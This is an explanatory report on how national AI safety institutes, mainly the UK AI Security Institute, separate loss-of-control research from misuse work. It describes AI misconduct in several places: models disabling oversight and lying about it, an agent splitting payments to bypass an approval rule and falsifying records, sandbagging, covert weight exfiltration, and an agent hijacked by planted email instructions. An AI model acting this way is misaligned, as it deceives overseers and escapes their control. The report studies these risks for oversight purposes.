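# Loss-of-control work inside national AI safety institutes: scope, staffing and how it differs from misuse work

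## Loss of control and the government bodies that study it

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer oversee, correct or shut down an AI system. Since late 2023, several governments have set up bodies that test the most capable AI systems for serious risks, and some have staff who work on loss of control. These bodies have different official names but are generally called AI safety institutes. The United Kingdom founded the first, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), which has published the most detail about its work on loss of control.

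The worry that people could lose control of AI is nearly as old as computing, and Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised it. It became more pressing when general-purpose AI systems, which can write, program and plan across many subjects, began to improve quickly.

### What counts as loss of control

Much of the official vocabulary comes from the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific review commissioned by countries at a 2023 summit and chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report defines a loss of control scenario as one in which one or more general-purpose AI systems end up beyond the control of any person or organisation, with "no clear path to regaining control". It describes two pathways to this outcome, passive and active.

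In passive loss of control, people hand decisions to a system and stop overseeing it properly, either because it is too opaque, complex or fast for them to follow or because they trust it so much that they no longer check it. For example, a housing office might use software to rank applications. At first, a caseworker reads each file before accepting the ranking. But the rankings are mostly sensible, the queue is long, and the neighbouring office clears its cases faster, so a year later she accepts the rankings without reading the files. The office can still overrule the software, but nobody there knows the files well enough to see when it should.

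Psychologists call her habit automation bias, and there is decent small-scale evidence for it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in an annotation task. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort. The experiment covered only one task, and it is far more speculative whether whole ministries or markets could come to rely on AI in the same way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) does include this among the possible routes, with AI systems gradually gaining economic, cultural and governmental influence until people lose control.

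In active loss of control, the system's own behaviour undermines human control. Suppose a small firm tells an AI system to pay its outstanding bills by Friday. Any payment above £5,000 needs the owner's approval, and the owner is on holiday. The system splits a £9,000 bill into two payments under the limit and records both as routine. Nobody told it to avoid the approval rule, but it has bypassed a check on its behaviour and left a false record.

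Neither business has lost control in the full sense, since somebody could still switch the software off. How much worse things must get before the term applies depends on the definition, which Bengio and colleagues changed in only part of their 2026 edition. Their chapter on loss of control now requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible", but their glossary keeps the 2025 phrase about "no clear path". The new wording covers a case that the old one arguably left out, where people know how to regain control but doing so would be ruinous, such as shutting down data centres on which hospitals and banks depend. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole emergency response scheme on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible".

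The 2026 chapter is also narrower. The 2025 chapter explained the passive pathway in the main text before concentrating on the active one. In 2026, passive loss of control appears only in a footnote, a glossary entry and some related discussion in a separate chapter on human autonomy. An institute that copied its remit from the newer chapter would leave out passive cases such as the housing office.

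European rules define loss of control more broadly. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes, refers to risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". An AI system that kept running for an hour after its operator ordered it to stop, until an engineer cut the power, would plausibly fall within this wording. It would fall well short of the 2026 report's definition, because cutting the power was easy. According to a House of Lords Library briefing, RAND, a research organisation that studied emergency preparedness for the UK government, recommended in July 2025 that governments and developers settle on a shared definition with criteria for detection. They have not yet done so, and the Singapore document, from August 2026, still uses the "no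 clear path" wording.

### What would have to go wrong

According to Bengio and colleagues, active loss of control requires that a system has the capabilities to undermine control, has a propensity to use them that way, and is deployed somewhere that gives it the opportunity.

Capability is what a system is able to do, and propensity is what it tends to do when left to act. A government that knew only a system's capabilities would badly misjudge the risk it poses. In one laboratory study described in the 2026 report, researchers told models to reach their goal "at all costs", and the models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. The study is good evidence of capability, but much weaker evidence of what the same models would do under ordinary instructions.

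The capabilities relevant to loss of control include deceiving people, evading monitoring, recognising when they are being tested, and copying software to new machines. No expert knows which combination would be enough to cause it. The concern centres on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the set of models under study changes with every major release. It centres even more on agents, which are AI systems that use tools such as a browser or a command line to carry out multi-step tasks with little or no human oversight. Unlike a chatbot, an agent can carry out a bad plan without needing a person to act on it.

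The question of propensity involves misalignment, meaning AI behaviour that conflicts with what developers or users intend. Misalignment can arise without malice. One cause is a faulty training signal. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* describes a study in which people with too little time rated an AI system's summaries of texts. The system came to produce summaries that were more convincing but less true, some with invented quotations, because those earned good ratings. A system can also learn the wrong lesson from a correct signal. Researchers rewarded a game-playing system for picking up a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the system ignored it and went to the old spot.

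The coin error is far from resistance to shutdown, and the two are usually linked by an argument about goals. Almost any goal is harder to reach reliably if an overseer can interrupt, so a sufficiently capable system with the wrong goal would have reason to avoid interruption. Even a machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee cannot do so once somebody has switched it off. Some mathematical models support this reasoning for highly capable, goal-directed systems. The 2025 publication warned that such models permit only limited conclusions, and it reported little evidence that errors like the coin one were a major cause of misalignment in general-purpose systems at the time.

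Opportunity, the remaining condition, is the one deployers control most directly. It depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what resources the AI system can reach, and what it has permission to do. An agent with access to cloud computing could create new computing resources for copies of itself, while a customer service chatbot built on the same model would not have that opportunity.

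Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with the help of an AI system, such as a cyberattack or an attempt to make a weapon. It differs from loss of control because the system may do exactly what its user wants. The two overlap when someone deliberately instructs a system to escape control. The 2025 writers thought this possible in principle and listed motives ranging from a wish to cause harm to the ethical belief that humanity should give way to superior machines. They had little evidence about how many people hold such motives.

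### The Bletchley summit and the first institutes

The UK hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which names both "intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" as possible sources of substantial risk. It also acknowledges the possibility of serious, even catastrophic, harm, "either deliberate or unintentional". A ministerial statement to the UK Parliament afterwards listed misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability as the dangers that attendees had found particularly pressing.

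The declaration's signatories promised to develop "relevant public sector capability and scientific research", but it did not require any country to found an institute. The UK launched the AI Safety Institute during the summit to succeed the smaller Frontier AI Taskforce. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) described the institute as the first state-backed organisation for advanced AI safety in the public interest, with a mission to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI.

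That founding paper tasked the institute with evaluating advanced AI systems, carrying out basic safety research, and passing information between companies, governments and researchers. Loss of control was one of four priorities for its early evaluations. The others were capabilities that malicious people could exploit, effects on society, and the strength of the safeguards that stop users from getting harmful help from a model. Under loss of control, the government wanted to test whether systems could deceive their operators, replicate autonomously or adapt to human attempts to intervene. It also wanted to track whether people could use AI systems to create more powerful ones.

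The institute was renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, but the outline of its work has not changed. It describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology that tests leading systems before and after release, informs policymakers in the UK and allied governments, and researches solutions. Most AI safety institutes do some mixture of testing, research and advising.

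Most of these institutes cannot block a model's release. The UK government said from the start that its institute "is not a regulator", has no responsibility for release decisions, and does not certify any system as safe through its evaluations. If its staff find something alarming in a model before release, they can tell the developer and ministers, but the developer still decides whether to release it. Companies may share more with a body that cannot punish them, but this arrangement makes the institute's influence depend on their cooperation and on ministers' willingness to listen.

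The United States founded an AI Safety Institute in the same month, under an executive order from President Biden, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Department of Commerce. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI). It continued to evaluate models and make voluntary agreements with companies, and FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described its primary role as more or less unchanged.

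After President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026), US CAISI was renamed again in autumn 2026. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the center had stopped publishing its research (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026). Later that month, however, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced that the center was seeking public comment on a draft document. "Uplift" usually means the extra ability that people gain from an AI system.

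### How likely experts think it is

Experts disagree about how likely loss of control is, more than is usual even for a new technology. Bengio and colleagues give no overall probability, but report that some experts consider such scenarios implausible, while others think them likely enough to deserve attention because the harm could be so severe, up to human extinction.

The disagreement is about the three conditions. Sceptics argue that AI systems will never acquire the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) collects the main arguments that the risk is serious. Cotra (2022) claimed that without specific countermeasures, the most straightforward way of developing advanced AI would probably lead to loss of control, because current training methods inadvertently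 produce misalignment. Dung (2025) gave a four-premise argument that humanity will be permanently disempowered by 2100. Aguirre argued that the danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence.

These arguments concern systems that did not exist when the arguments were made, and experiments on existing models cannot settle them. Bengio and colleagues concede that the evidence is still insufficient to determine whether today's capabilities and propensities would scale up into loss of control. Governments therefore have to decide how much to prepare without a consensus estimate of the risk. In October 2025, Sir Ken McCallum, the head of the UK's domestic security service MI5, took a position that many officials could probably accept. He said he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios", but that it would be "reckless" to ignore the potential for harm.

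For a time, there was near agreement about present systems, as opposed to future ones. In a briefing for a debate on 8 January 2026, the House of Lords Library told peers that experts agreed AI systems were "currently not capable of undermining human control". This was based on the International AI Safety Report of January 2025 and an October 2025 update, and the original finding covered only active loss of control. The Library also noted AISI's view, from December 2025, that some of the capabilities a model would need to evade control were improving.

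In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues still held that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control. They pointed out that agents lost track of long tasks and that models could not reliably complete key steps of self-replication. Some of the replication results came from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, which developers had long surpassed by the end of the year.

Incidents in mid-2026, in which AI agents acted outside the limits their developers had set, changed the discussion about loss of control. Tom's Hardware reported in September that the AI company Anthropic had listed "existential risk to humanity" among the risk factors in its prospectus for investors. The Straits Times article *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that on 30 November the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, read to a parliamentary committee from a letter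 AISI had sent him. AISI was "highly uncertain" but believed that without a change of course, AI capabilities could outrun people's "ability to oversee and control them". Part of its reason was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human involvement. AISI thought this prospect had come "a lot closer in recent months".

The letter is a forecast and does not directly contradict the January briefing, since a system can be controllable today even if its successors are not. But the burden of proof has shifted. In January the Lords Library could reassure peers by citing what systems could not do, whereas by November AISI was warning that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

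## How loss-of-control work differs from misuse work

In *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, published in March 2025, the AI Security Institute (AISI) assigned misuse to a Safeguards Analysis team and loss of control to two other teams, Control and Alignment.

A technical reason for keeping loss-of-control and misuse work apart is that most safeguards against misuse deal with a person who asks a model for something harmful. AISI warned that nobody had designed these safeguards to withstand a misaligned system that deliberately works around them. For example, a filter that blocks questions about nerve agents will not detect a coding agent that quietly weakens the security of the company running it.

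Control and alignment are different responses to that second kind of threat. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* page, written for researchers seeking grants, describes control as stopping AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and alignment as designing systems that do not attempt them. AISI wants both because it expects control methods to become unreliable once systems are too capable for human auditors to follow.

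### How AISI divides the work

The AI Security Institute (AISI) gives the fullest account of its work in *Our Research Agenda*, which came out on 6 May 2025 according to techUK's *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025). It covers six risk areas, three of which are plainly about misuse. Cyber Misuse covers attacks on computer systems, and Criminal Misuse covers other crimes. Dual-use Science covers scientific skills with good uses that could also help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. AISI leaves the details of that last area out of the public document.

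At AISI, loss of control belongs mainly to a fourth area, Autonomous Systems. Its staff study whether models can get round the measures meant to contain them, and whether they tend to try. The area's official definition covers both systems that take harmful action without meaningful human oversight and "misuse of AI systems escalating out of control", so it includes cases that begin with a malicious person.

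The remaining areas, Societal Resilience and Human Influence, fit neither label well. Societal Resilience includes "widespread human overreliance on AI systems", which is close to passive loss of control. Human Influence covers manipulation, and AISI calls the behaviour it studies there a critical link in the chain of events leading to loss of control. The agenda lists safeguards, control and alignment separately, as research on solutions.

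The AI Security Institute's "About" page also gives a question for each team it lists. The cyber misuse team asks how much AI can assist with attacks, and the safeguards team asks how well current protections prevent misuse. The autonomy team asks how capable systems are at doing AI research, copying themselves, manipulating people and evading control. The alignment team asks how reliably systems behave as intended, and the control team asks how people can oversee a system that is somewhat misaligned. These last three questions correspond roughly to the conditions for active loss of control, since autonomy work measures capability, alignment work examines propensity, and control work limits opportunity. The page doesn't mention chemical and biological misuse, but it lists only examples, so the omission does not show that the work has stopped.

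The AI Security Institute (AISI) has since reorganised its testing. AISI's *Expression of Interest*, an undated job advertisement, describes a single Red Team, a group that attacks systems to find their weaknesses, with three sub-teams. The Alignment sub-team looks for signs of misalignment such as deception, sabotage of research and a model's attempts to copy itself out of a company's systems. The Misuse sub-team attacks safeguards. The Control sub-team works with companies to find failures in the measures that constrain their AI systems. The sub-teams share methods, tools and findings. This arrangement appears to be current, since AISI's *Misuse Red Team* advertisement, which closed on 30 September 2026, also places misuse testing in a wider Red Team.

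Misuse and loss of control therefore remain separate subjects, but one team now covers both. This makes sense because much of the skill carries over. The acting lead of the alignment sub-team previously evaluated safeguards against misuse, according to MATS's *UK AISI Alignment Red Team*, a page from a research training programme. Other bodies also keep the subjects separate. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* has a separate heading for loss-of-control risk assessment, and the guardrails in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* from December 2026 treat human control and keeping AI from "bad actors" as separate aims.

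### The two kinds of work compared

| | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the harm | A person who wants to cause it | A system that acts against its operator's wishes, or people who stop overseeing it |
| Evidence available | Records of past crimes and attacks, studies with human volunteers, attacks on real safeguards | Capability tests, staged experiments, a small number of incidents |
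| What a test must show | How much the model helps an attacker, and how hard its safeguards are to break | Whether a system could undermine control, whether it tends to, and whether controls hold if it tries |
| When the risk arises | Mostly when outsiders gain access | From internal deployment onwards |
| Main remedies | Refusals, filters, vetting of users, monitoring of accounts | Restricted permissions, monitoring of the system, alignment research |
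| Main UK partners | Cyber security, policing and defence bodies | AI developers, outside researchers, the national security community |

Misuse and loss-of-control work differ in what a test must show, and this difference has the most practical consequences. To study criminal misuse, AISI wrote a large set of requests for help with crimes, such as how to embezzle from a company without alerting its auditors. Another model then graded each answer as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. This measures whether a model will help, but AISI acknowledges that it does not measure how useful the help is. To measure that, AISI plans studies comparing people who have an AI model with people who have only an internet search. The second group shows what would have happened without the AI, a comparison that loss-of-control work mostly lacks.

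For loss of control, AISI built a benchmark of 50 tasks to measure the skills a system would need to replicate itself across the internet. One task tests whether a model can smuggle out a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, while finishing a legitimate job and avoiding detection by an AI judge. Passing shows that a model has the capability, but testers need separate evidence about its propensity to do so and about whether a real company's monitoring would catch it.

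AISI has sketched how a company might argue that its monitoring is good enough. The company would have to show that its red team had drawn out the system's full ability to leak data, that the controls would work at least as well in real use as in testing, and that it had estimated the remaining risk cautiously.

Loss-of-control testers also face the possibility that the model is working against the test. AISI calls deliberate underperformance sandbagging, and it plans to test three versions of it, in which a model misbehaves so rarely that a small sample misses it, waits for a date after testing has ended, or recognises that it is being evaluated and holds back. Sandbagging would spoil misuse results as well. If a model hid its knowledge of biology, a misuse team could wrongly conclude that it would be little help to a weapon maker, so misuse staff have a direct interest in what their colleagues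 learn about sandbagging.

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* has headline results for both kinds of work. On misuse, staff compared two models released six months apart and found a 40-fold difference in the effort experts needed to jailbreak them (get round their safeguards) for some kinds of request, though they found weaknesses in every system tested. On loss of control, success rates in self-replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. The misuse figure is closer to the real harm because a criminal would face the same safeguards as the experts, while the replication figure measures only capability.

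Misuse and loss-of-control work also differ in when testing is useful. Outsiders usually cannot misuse a model before they have access to it, so testing for misuse just before public release makes sense. AISI's control work concentrates on AI systems deployed inside the companies that build them, where they may have access to sensitive code and infrastructure. Such a model could spend months in the setting that worries AISI most before it is ready for release, so an institute that can test only just before release would test it too late. However, a company insider could misuse an unreleased model, and some loss-of-control risks, such as an office's overreliance on automated decisions, would normally develop long after release.

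Misuse and loss of control need different remedies. To prevent misuse, a developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, watch for suspicious users, and reserve the most capable version for vetted users. Many of these measures become unworkable once the developer publishes the weights, because users can then run the model on their own machines and train away its refusals. None of them does much about a misaligned agent that the developer itself has put to work. The remedies for that risk are to restrict what the agent can access, have other AI systems and people check its actions, and make progress on alignment, but these are less dependable. In a November 2026 letter to the Prime Minister, AISI described "significant limitations" in current safety techniques, The Straits Times reported.

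Misuse staff can also turn to agencies that were fighting the same harms before AI made them easier. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced in February 2025 that a new criminal misuse team would work jointly with the Home Office, and named the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory as partners. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* gives research funding through the Alignment Project as the response to possible loss of control. In practice, the closest partners for loss-of-control work are the AI companies, which own the systems and know how they constrain them. That makes it harder for an institute to check what the companies tell it against an independent source.

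### Why misuse risk models are more mature

A risk model sets out, step by step, how a harm could come about. In early 2026, the AI Security Institute recruited a team to build such models for AI agents. In its advertisement, *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations*, the institute said that these models "remain far less developed" than those for cybersecurity and for chemical and biological threats.

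The most likely explanation is that misuse usually involves a familiar crime committed with a new tool. Security agencies have studied thousands of computer intrusions and know the usual stages: an attacker finds a weakness, gets in, moves through the network and steals or destroys something. An analyst can identify the stages where an AI system would help and test those. Motives are also easier to understand, since some people clearly want to rob companies.

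Analysts of loss of control have no past cases of the full harm to study. They also have to estimate what future systems will tend to do, while researchers still disagree about how to measure this in present ones. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found no consensus on which capabilities a system would need to cause loss of control, what smaller skills make them up, or how strong they would have to be. Researchers do not agree on whether a system would need to be able to copy itself. There is also no accepted way to add up several capabilities that are each below a worrying level.

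AISI has borrowed methods from nuclear power and aviation. In fault tree analysis, for example, an engineer starts from an accident and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could produce it. This works best when engineers know how often each part fails. Nobody has comparable figures for misaligned AI, so the tree can show which failures matter but not how likely the accident is.

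Some misuse risk models are weak too. AISI says it is uncertain which kinds of crime AI is most likely to increase, or what the consequences would be. A better risk model also does not indicate a bigger risk, but a minister who receives a detailed briefing on cyberattacks and a vague one on loss of control could easily conclude that cyberattacks are the bigger risk.

### Apollo Research's taxonomy as a boundary

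Stix and colleagues wanted to give policymakers a definition of loss of control they could act on. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions. Only 12 described the outcome concretely enough to estimate its economic cost. They rated these 12 on severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm).

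The result is a taxonomy with three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience but is easy to contain. One example is an AI agent that bought something when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall here.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction. The other four scenarios fall here.

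Stix and colleagues set the line between Deviation and Bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of economic damage, and they do not count anything below it as loss of control. They started from a 2011 US government assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, and adjusted that figure for inflation. They call their boundaries approximate.

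The scores support this line less than the graph suggests. The researchers scored each scenario from 0 to 100 with the formula 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴), which sets the top of the scale at $550 trillion. A cost of $1.4 billion scores 62. But the least costly of the 12 scenarios costs $30 billion and scores about 71, so a line at $5 billion or $20 billion would have sorted them all the same way. People who write loss-of-control scenarios also tend to write about disasters, so the absence of smaller events among the 12 is weak evidence that such events are different in kind.

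The researchers also used the same cost estimate for both scales because they found little about persistence in the literature. The graph therefore cannot distinguish an expensive failure that an engineer stops in ten minutes from a low-cost one that nobody can stop. An institute would want to treat these very differently, and Stix and colleagues list such cases as a subject for future research.

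A more basic problem with using the taxonomy to divide work between teams is that it ranks events by severity, and misuse can be just as severe. The 12 scenarios are grouped by outcome, with two under "engineered pandemics", and a pandemic could start with a terrorist or with an AI system acting alone. Stix and colleagues offer a partial test elsewhere. They argue that loss of control is implausible without a malfunction, which may or may not be misalignment. That would exclude a criminal whose model does exactly what he asks. But they note that misuse could itself cause a malfunction, and they leave such cases outside their scope, along with the gradual disempowerment of people. The taxonomy therefore does not cover mixed cases or much of passive loss of control, which are the cases an institute would find hardest to assign.

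An institute that used Deviation as its cut-off would also throw away useful evidence. Stix and colleagues say that some small failures may be "canaries in the coal mine" for worse ones. The three degrees are better suited to deciding how urgently to respond once someone is responsible for a case. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a summary of the study, recommends them for a similar purpose, arguing that each degree calls for different legal duties and responses.

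The study's preparedness framework is more immediately useful. Because experts disagree about dangerous capabilities, it focuses on three things that deployers control. The deployment context is what the system is for and where it operates. A system that transcribes old military documents is much less risky than one that helps select targets. Affordances are the tools and resources a system can reach, and permissions are what it may do with them. For example, an agent might be able to open a social media site without having permission to post on it. The advice is to give each system only what its task requires, to think through everything a new tool would make possible, and to expect that future systems may talk users into granting them more. Some deployments, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, should not happen at all.

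Stix and colleagues doubt that these limits will last. They expect commercial and strategic pressure to push AI systems into sensitive settings and give them ever wider access, until society reaches a "state of vulnerability" in which a single malfunction could set off a disaster. They think loss of control would then probably follow eventually, since nobody can prove in advance that a complex system will never malfunction. That premise is sound, but it does not show how likely a disastrous malfunction is in any given year, and the study makes no estimate. The practical advice is sound whatever the likelihood, and it would limit the damage from a criminal who takes over an agent as well as from an agent that misbehaves unprompted.

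### A procedure for sorting cases

The procedure below is this report's suggestion, not AISI's. Staff should ask all three of its questions about every case, because a "yes" to the first does not settle the others. "Operator" means whoever set the system to work.

1. Did a person intend the harm? If so, the misuse team is involved.
2. Did the system exceed its authority, by doing something its operator had neither asked for nor allowed? If so, the loss-of-control team is involved.
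3. Could its operator still stop it, in practice and in time? If not, the loss-of-control team is involved and the case is more urgent.

The second and third questions resemble the definition that the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) used in February 2026, in which models depart so far from their authorised constraints that a human operator can no longer prevent or limit the outcome. That definition requires both conditions, but here either is enough, because the second question can identify a problem while it is still easy to stop, and the third can identify an office that no longer checks a system, even if the system never broke a rule.

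| Case | Did a person intend the harm? | Did the system exceed its authority? | Could its operator still stop it? | Who takes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal uses a model to break into a company | Yes | No | Yes | Misuse |
| An agent breaches a third party during a test | No | Yes | Usually | Loss of control leads, with cyber specialists |
| Planted instructions hijack an agent | Yes | Yes | If they notice soon enough | Misuse leads, with control specialists |
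| An agency gradually stops checking automated decisions | No | No | Only on paper | Loss of control leads, with societal resilience staff |

**The criminal.** This is ordinary misuse as long as the model does what the criminal wants. If his software spreads to machines he never chose, or keeps going after he tells it to stop, the second and third answers change and the loss-of-control team should join. The first question may also take time to answer. When an attack "enabled using AI tools" disrupted the UK's Department for Work and Pensions in November 2026, the authorities did not initially know who was responsible, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. Both teams should look at such a case until they know more.

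Suppose a company asks an agent to break into a practice server, and the agent breaks into another company's real one. Agents did act outside their developers' limits in mid-2026. Such a breach could easily be misclassified, because the test belongs to the cyber misuse programme, whose staff want to know how good the agent is at hacking and could blame a faulty test network. They may be right. If the agent had no way of knowing that the server was real, much of the fault lies with the people who set up the test. But if it had clear limits and crossed them, the breach is evidence more of a control problem than of cyber skill. The loss-of-control team should read the logs and decide which explanation fits, while the cyber specialists work out what the agent did and help the victim.

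Suppose a scheduling assistant opens an email with hidden text telling it to send client files to an unknown address, and it obeys. AISI treats such attacks as a matter for its safeguards staff, and its first public contest for finding AI vulnerabilities was about agent hijacking. It makes sense for the misuse team to lead, since somebody planted the text and may do so again. But if that team only improves the filter that screens incoming email, it won't address why a scheduling assistant could send client files to strangers at all. Control specialists understand such permissions better. To the operator, a hijacked agent looks much like a misaligned one, and the same restrictions would help against either.

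**The agency.** Nobody means any harm, and the software stays within its instructions, so a team that waits for an attack or a broken rule would never investigate. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) includes this failure, the same automation bias as in the housing office, among its roughly 30 general patterns. Staff can identify it with the third question if they ask whether anyone could stop the system in practice. The loss-of-control team should lead because oversight has failed, but its members may know more about attacking models than about how offices work. AISI's plans for Societal Resilience include interviews, case studies and field observation, which are better ways to find out whether caseworkers still read their files.

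### When neither team or both teams own a case

The agency is the case that most likely no team would take responsibility for. The systems-thinking study describes a related pattern in the oversight of AI systems, in which an overseer sees accurately what a system is doing but has a list of threats that omits the actual harm. An institute could make the same mistake. Its misuse team would see no attacker, its red team would see no disobedient model, and each could correctly say that the matter was outside its remit. Nobody would then write a risk model or design a test, and ministers would hear about the problem only after it had hurt someone.

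Joint ownership causes different problems. In the hijacking case, two teams might ask the developer for the same logs, rate the incident differently and send the minister conflicting advice. Or neither might ask about permissions because each assumed the other had. Overlapping requests may also make a company slower to answer, which matters to an institute that depends on its goodwill.

Sharing methods and tools, as AISI's sub-teams do, should make cooperation easier, but it does not determine who is responsible for a particular case. An institute can settle that with little effort by naming one lead for each case, recording which questions the second team must answer, and reclassifying the case when the facts change. Cases that fit neither team should go by default to the loss-of-control team, because the Home Office, the NCSC and the police already work on misuse and can catch what the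 misuse team misses.

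## How the work relates to harms already occurring

AI is already causing harm through fraud, abusive imagery and discrimination. A government has to decide how to divide its institute's effort between these harms and loss of control. In the UK, ministers decide which subjects the AI Security Institute (AISI) covers, and its leaders allocate staff among them. Ministers made their clearest choice of subjects in February 2025, when they replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name.

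### The renaming of February 2025

Peter Kyle, then Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February. Ten days later he explained it in a written statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), and in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons committee that scrutinised his department. In the letter, Kyle (2025) said the institute would focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

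Kyle removed bias and freedom of speech from the institute's remit. He wrote that his department was dealing with them elsewhere, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance, which is meant to ensure that organisations adopt AI safely and responsibly. As he described them, neither has much to do with freedom of speech.

Kyle had separated security from rights, rather than future risks from present harms. AISI gained a new criminal misuse team to work on fraud and abusive imagery, which are present harms. Manipulation and overreliance on AI also stayed, as the Human Influence and Societal Resilience parts of the research agenda that AISI published three months later. Discrimination was the subject that clearly lost its place.

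He told Parliament that the new name reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". That is hard to reconcile with the institute's founding paper, which made effects on society one of four early priorities. A year later, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave a different account in evidence to MPs and peers on the Joint Committee on Human Rights (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). Narayan said that the institute had increasingly concentrated on national security and that the new name had probably helped it to recruit. He admitted that his account was second-hand.

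Other bodies handle most of what AISI does not. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026) reports that at least 13 UK regulators have some responsibility for AI, with none of them dedicated to it. The table shows how responsibility for the main present harms is divided.

| Present harm | AISI's role | Who else is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud, abusive imagery and other crime | Criminal misuse team | Home Office and police |
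| Manipulation and misinformation | Research on human influence | Largely nobody, since Ofcom, the communications regulator, has no power over misinformation on social media |
| Discrimination | Outside its remit | Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) |
| Breaches of privacy | Not named in its remit | Information Commissioner's Office |
| Illegal content and risks to children online | Shares what it learns with Ofcom | Ofcom |
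| Mistakes by AI in public services | Research on overreliance | Each government department, with shared standards from the Government Digital Service |

Loss of control received little attention in these documents. The press release from the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology did not mention it. Kyle gave it one sentence in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, saying that the institute's scientists "want to understand how AI could undermine human control". He discussed it last in the statement and the letter, citing the *International AI Safety Report* on risks that come "from the models themselves".

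Fortune (2025) asked Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, why the institute no longer focused on societal risks or on AI getting out of control. The premise was wrong about loss of control, since AISI publicly described its Control and Alignment teams within a month. The mistake was understandable for anyone who had read only the press release. An institute that wants this work to continue under a new minister should put it in a written remit, because one sentence in a speech gives it very little protection.

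### Why loss of control might need its own staff

The most familiar argument is how severe the harm could be. Kyle wrote that the country "cannot afford to ignore" risks from the models themselves, even though nobody yet knows their full extent. Others go much further. The LabourList opinion article *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) called for a law against developing superintelligence (AI smarter than humans), with AISI as the regulator. According to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*, more than 100 parliamentarians backed a campaign for tighter rules by the group ControlAI, which compared the danger to that of nuclear weapons.

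Severity alone can't justify a staffing decision, because the most frightening scenario would then always take priority, however unlikely it was. The arguments about timing and about who else would do the work are better.

ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that AISI found the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, AISI put the doubling time at under five months. At five months per doubling, task length would double about seven times during a three-year research project, making the tasks more than 100 times longer. The trend covers only cyber tasks and may slow down. Still, research on controlling AI systems takes years, so a government that waited for clear proof of danger before hiring anyone would probably start too late.

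Little other government work addresses loss of control. Ofcom, the Information Commissioner's Office and the EHRC cannot approve or refuse a new AI product, and Narayan pointed to AISI as the body that examines models before release. AI companies study how to control their own systems, but they have a commercial interest in what they find. If AISI stopped this work, no British regulator would be ready to take it over.

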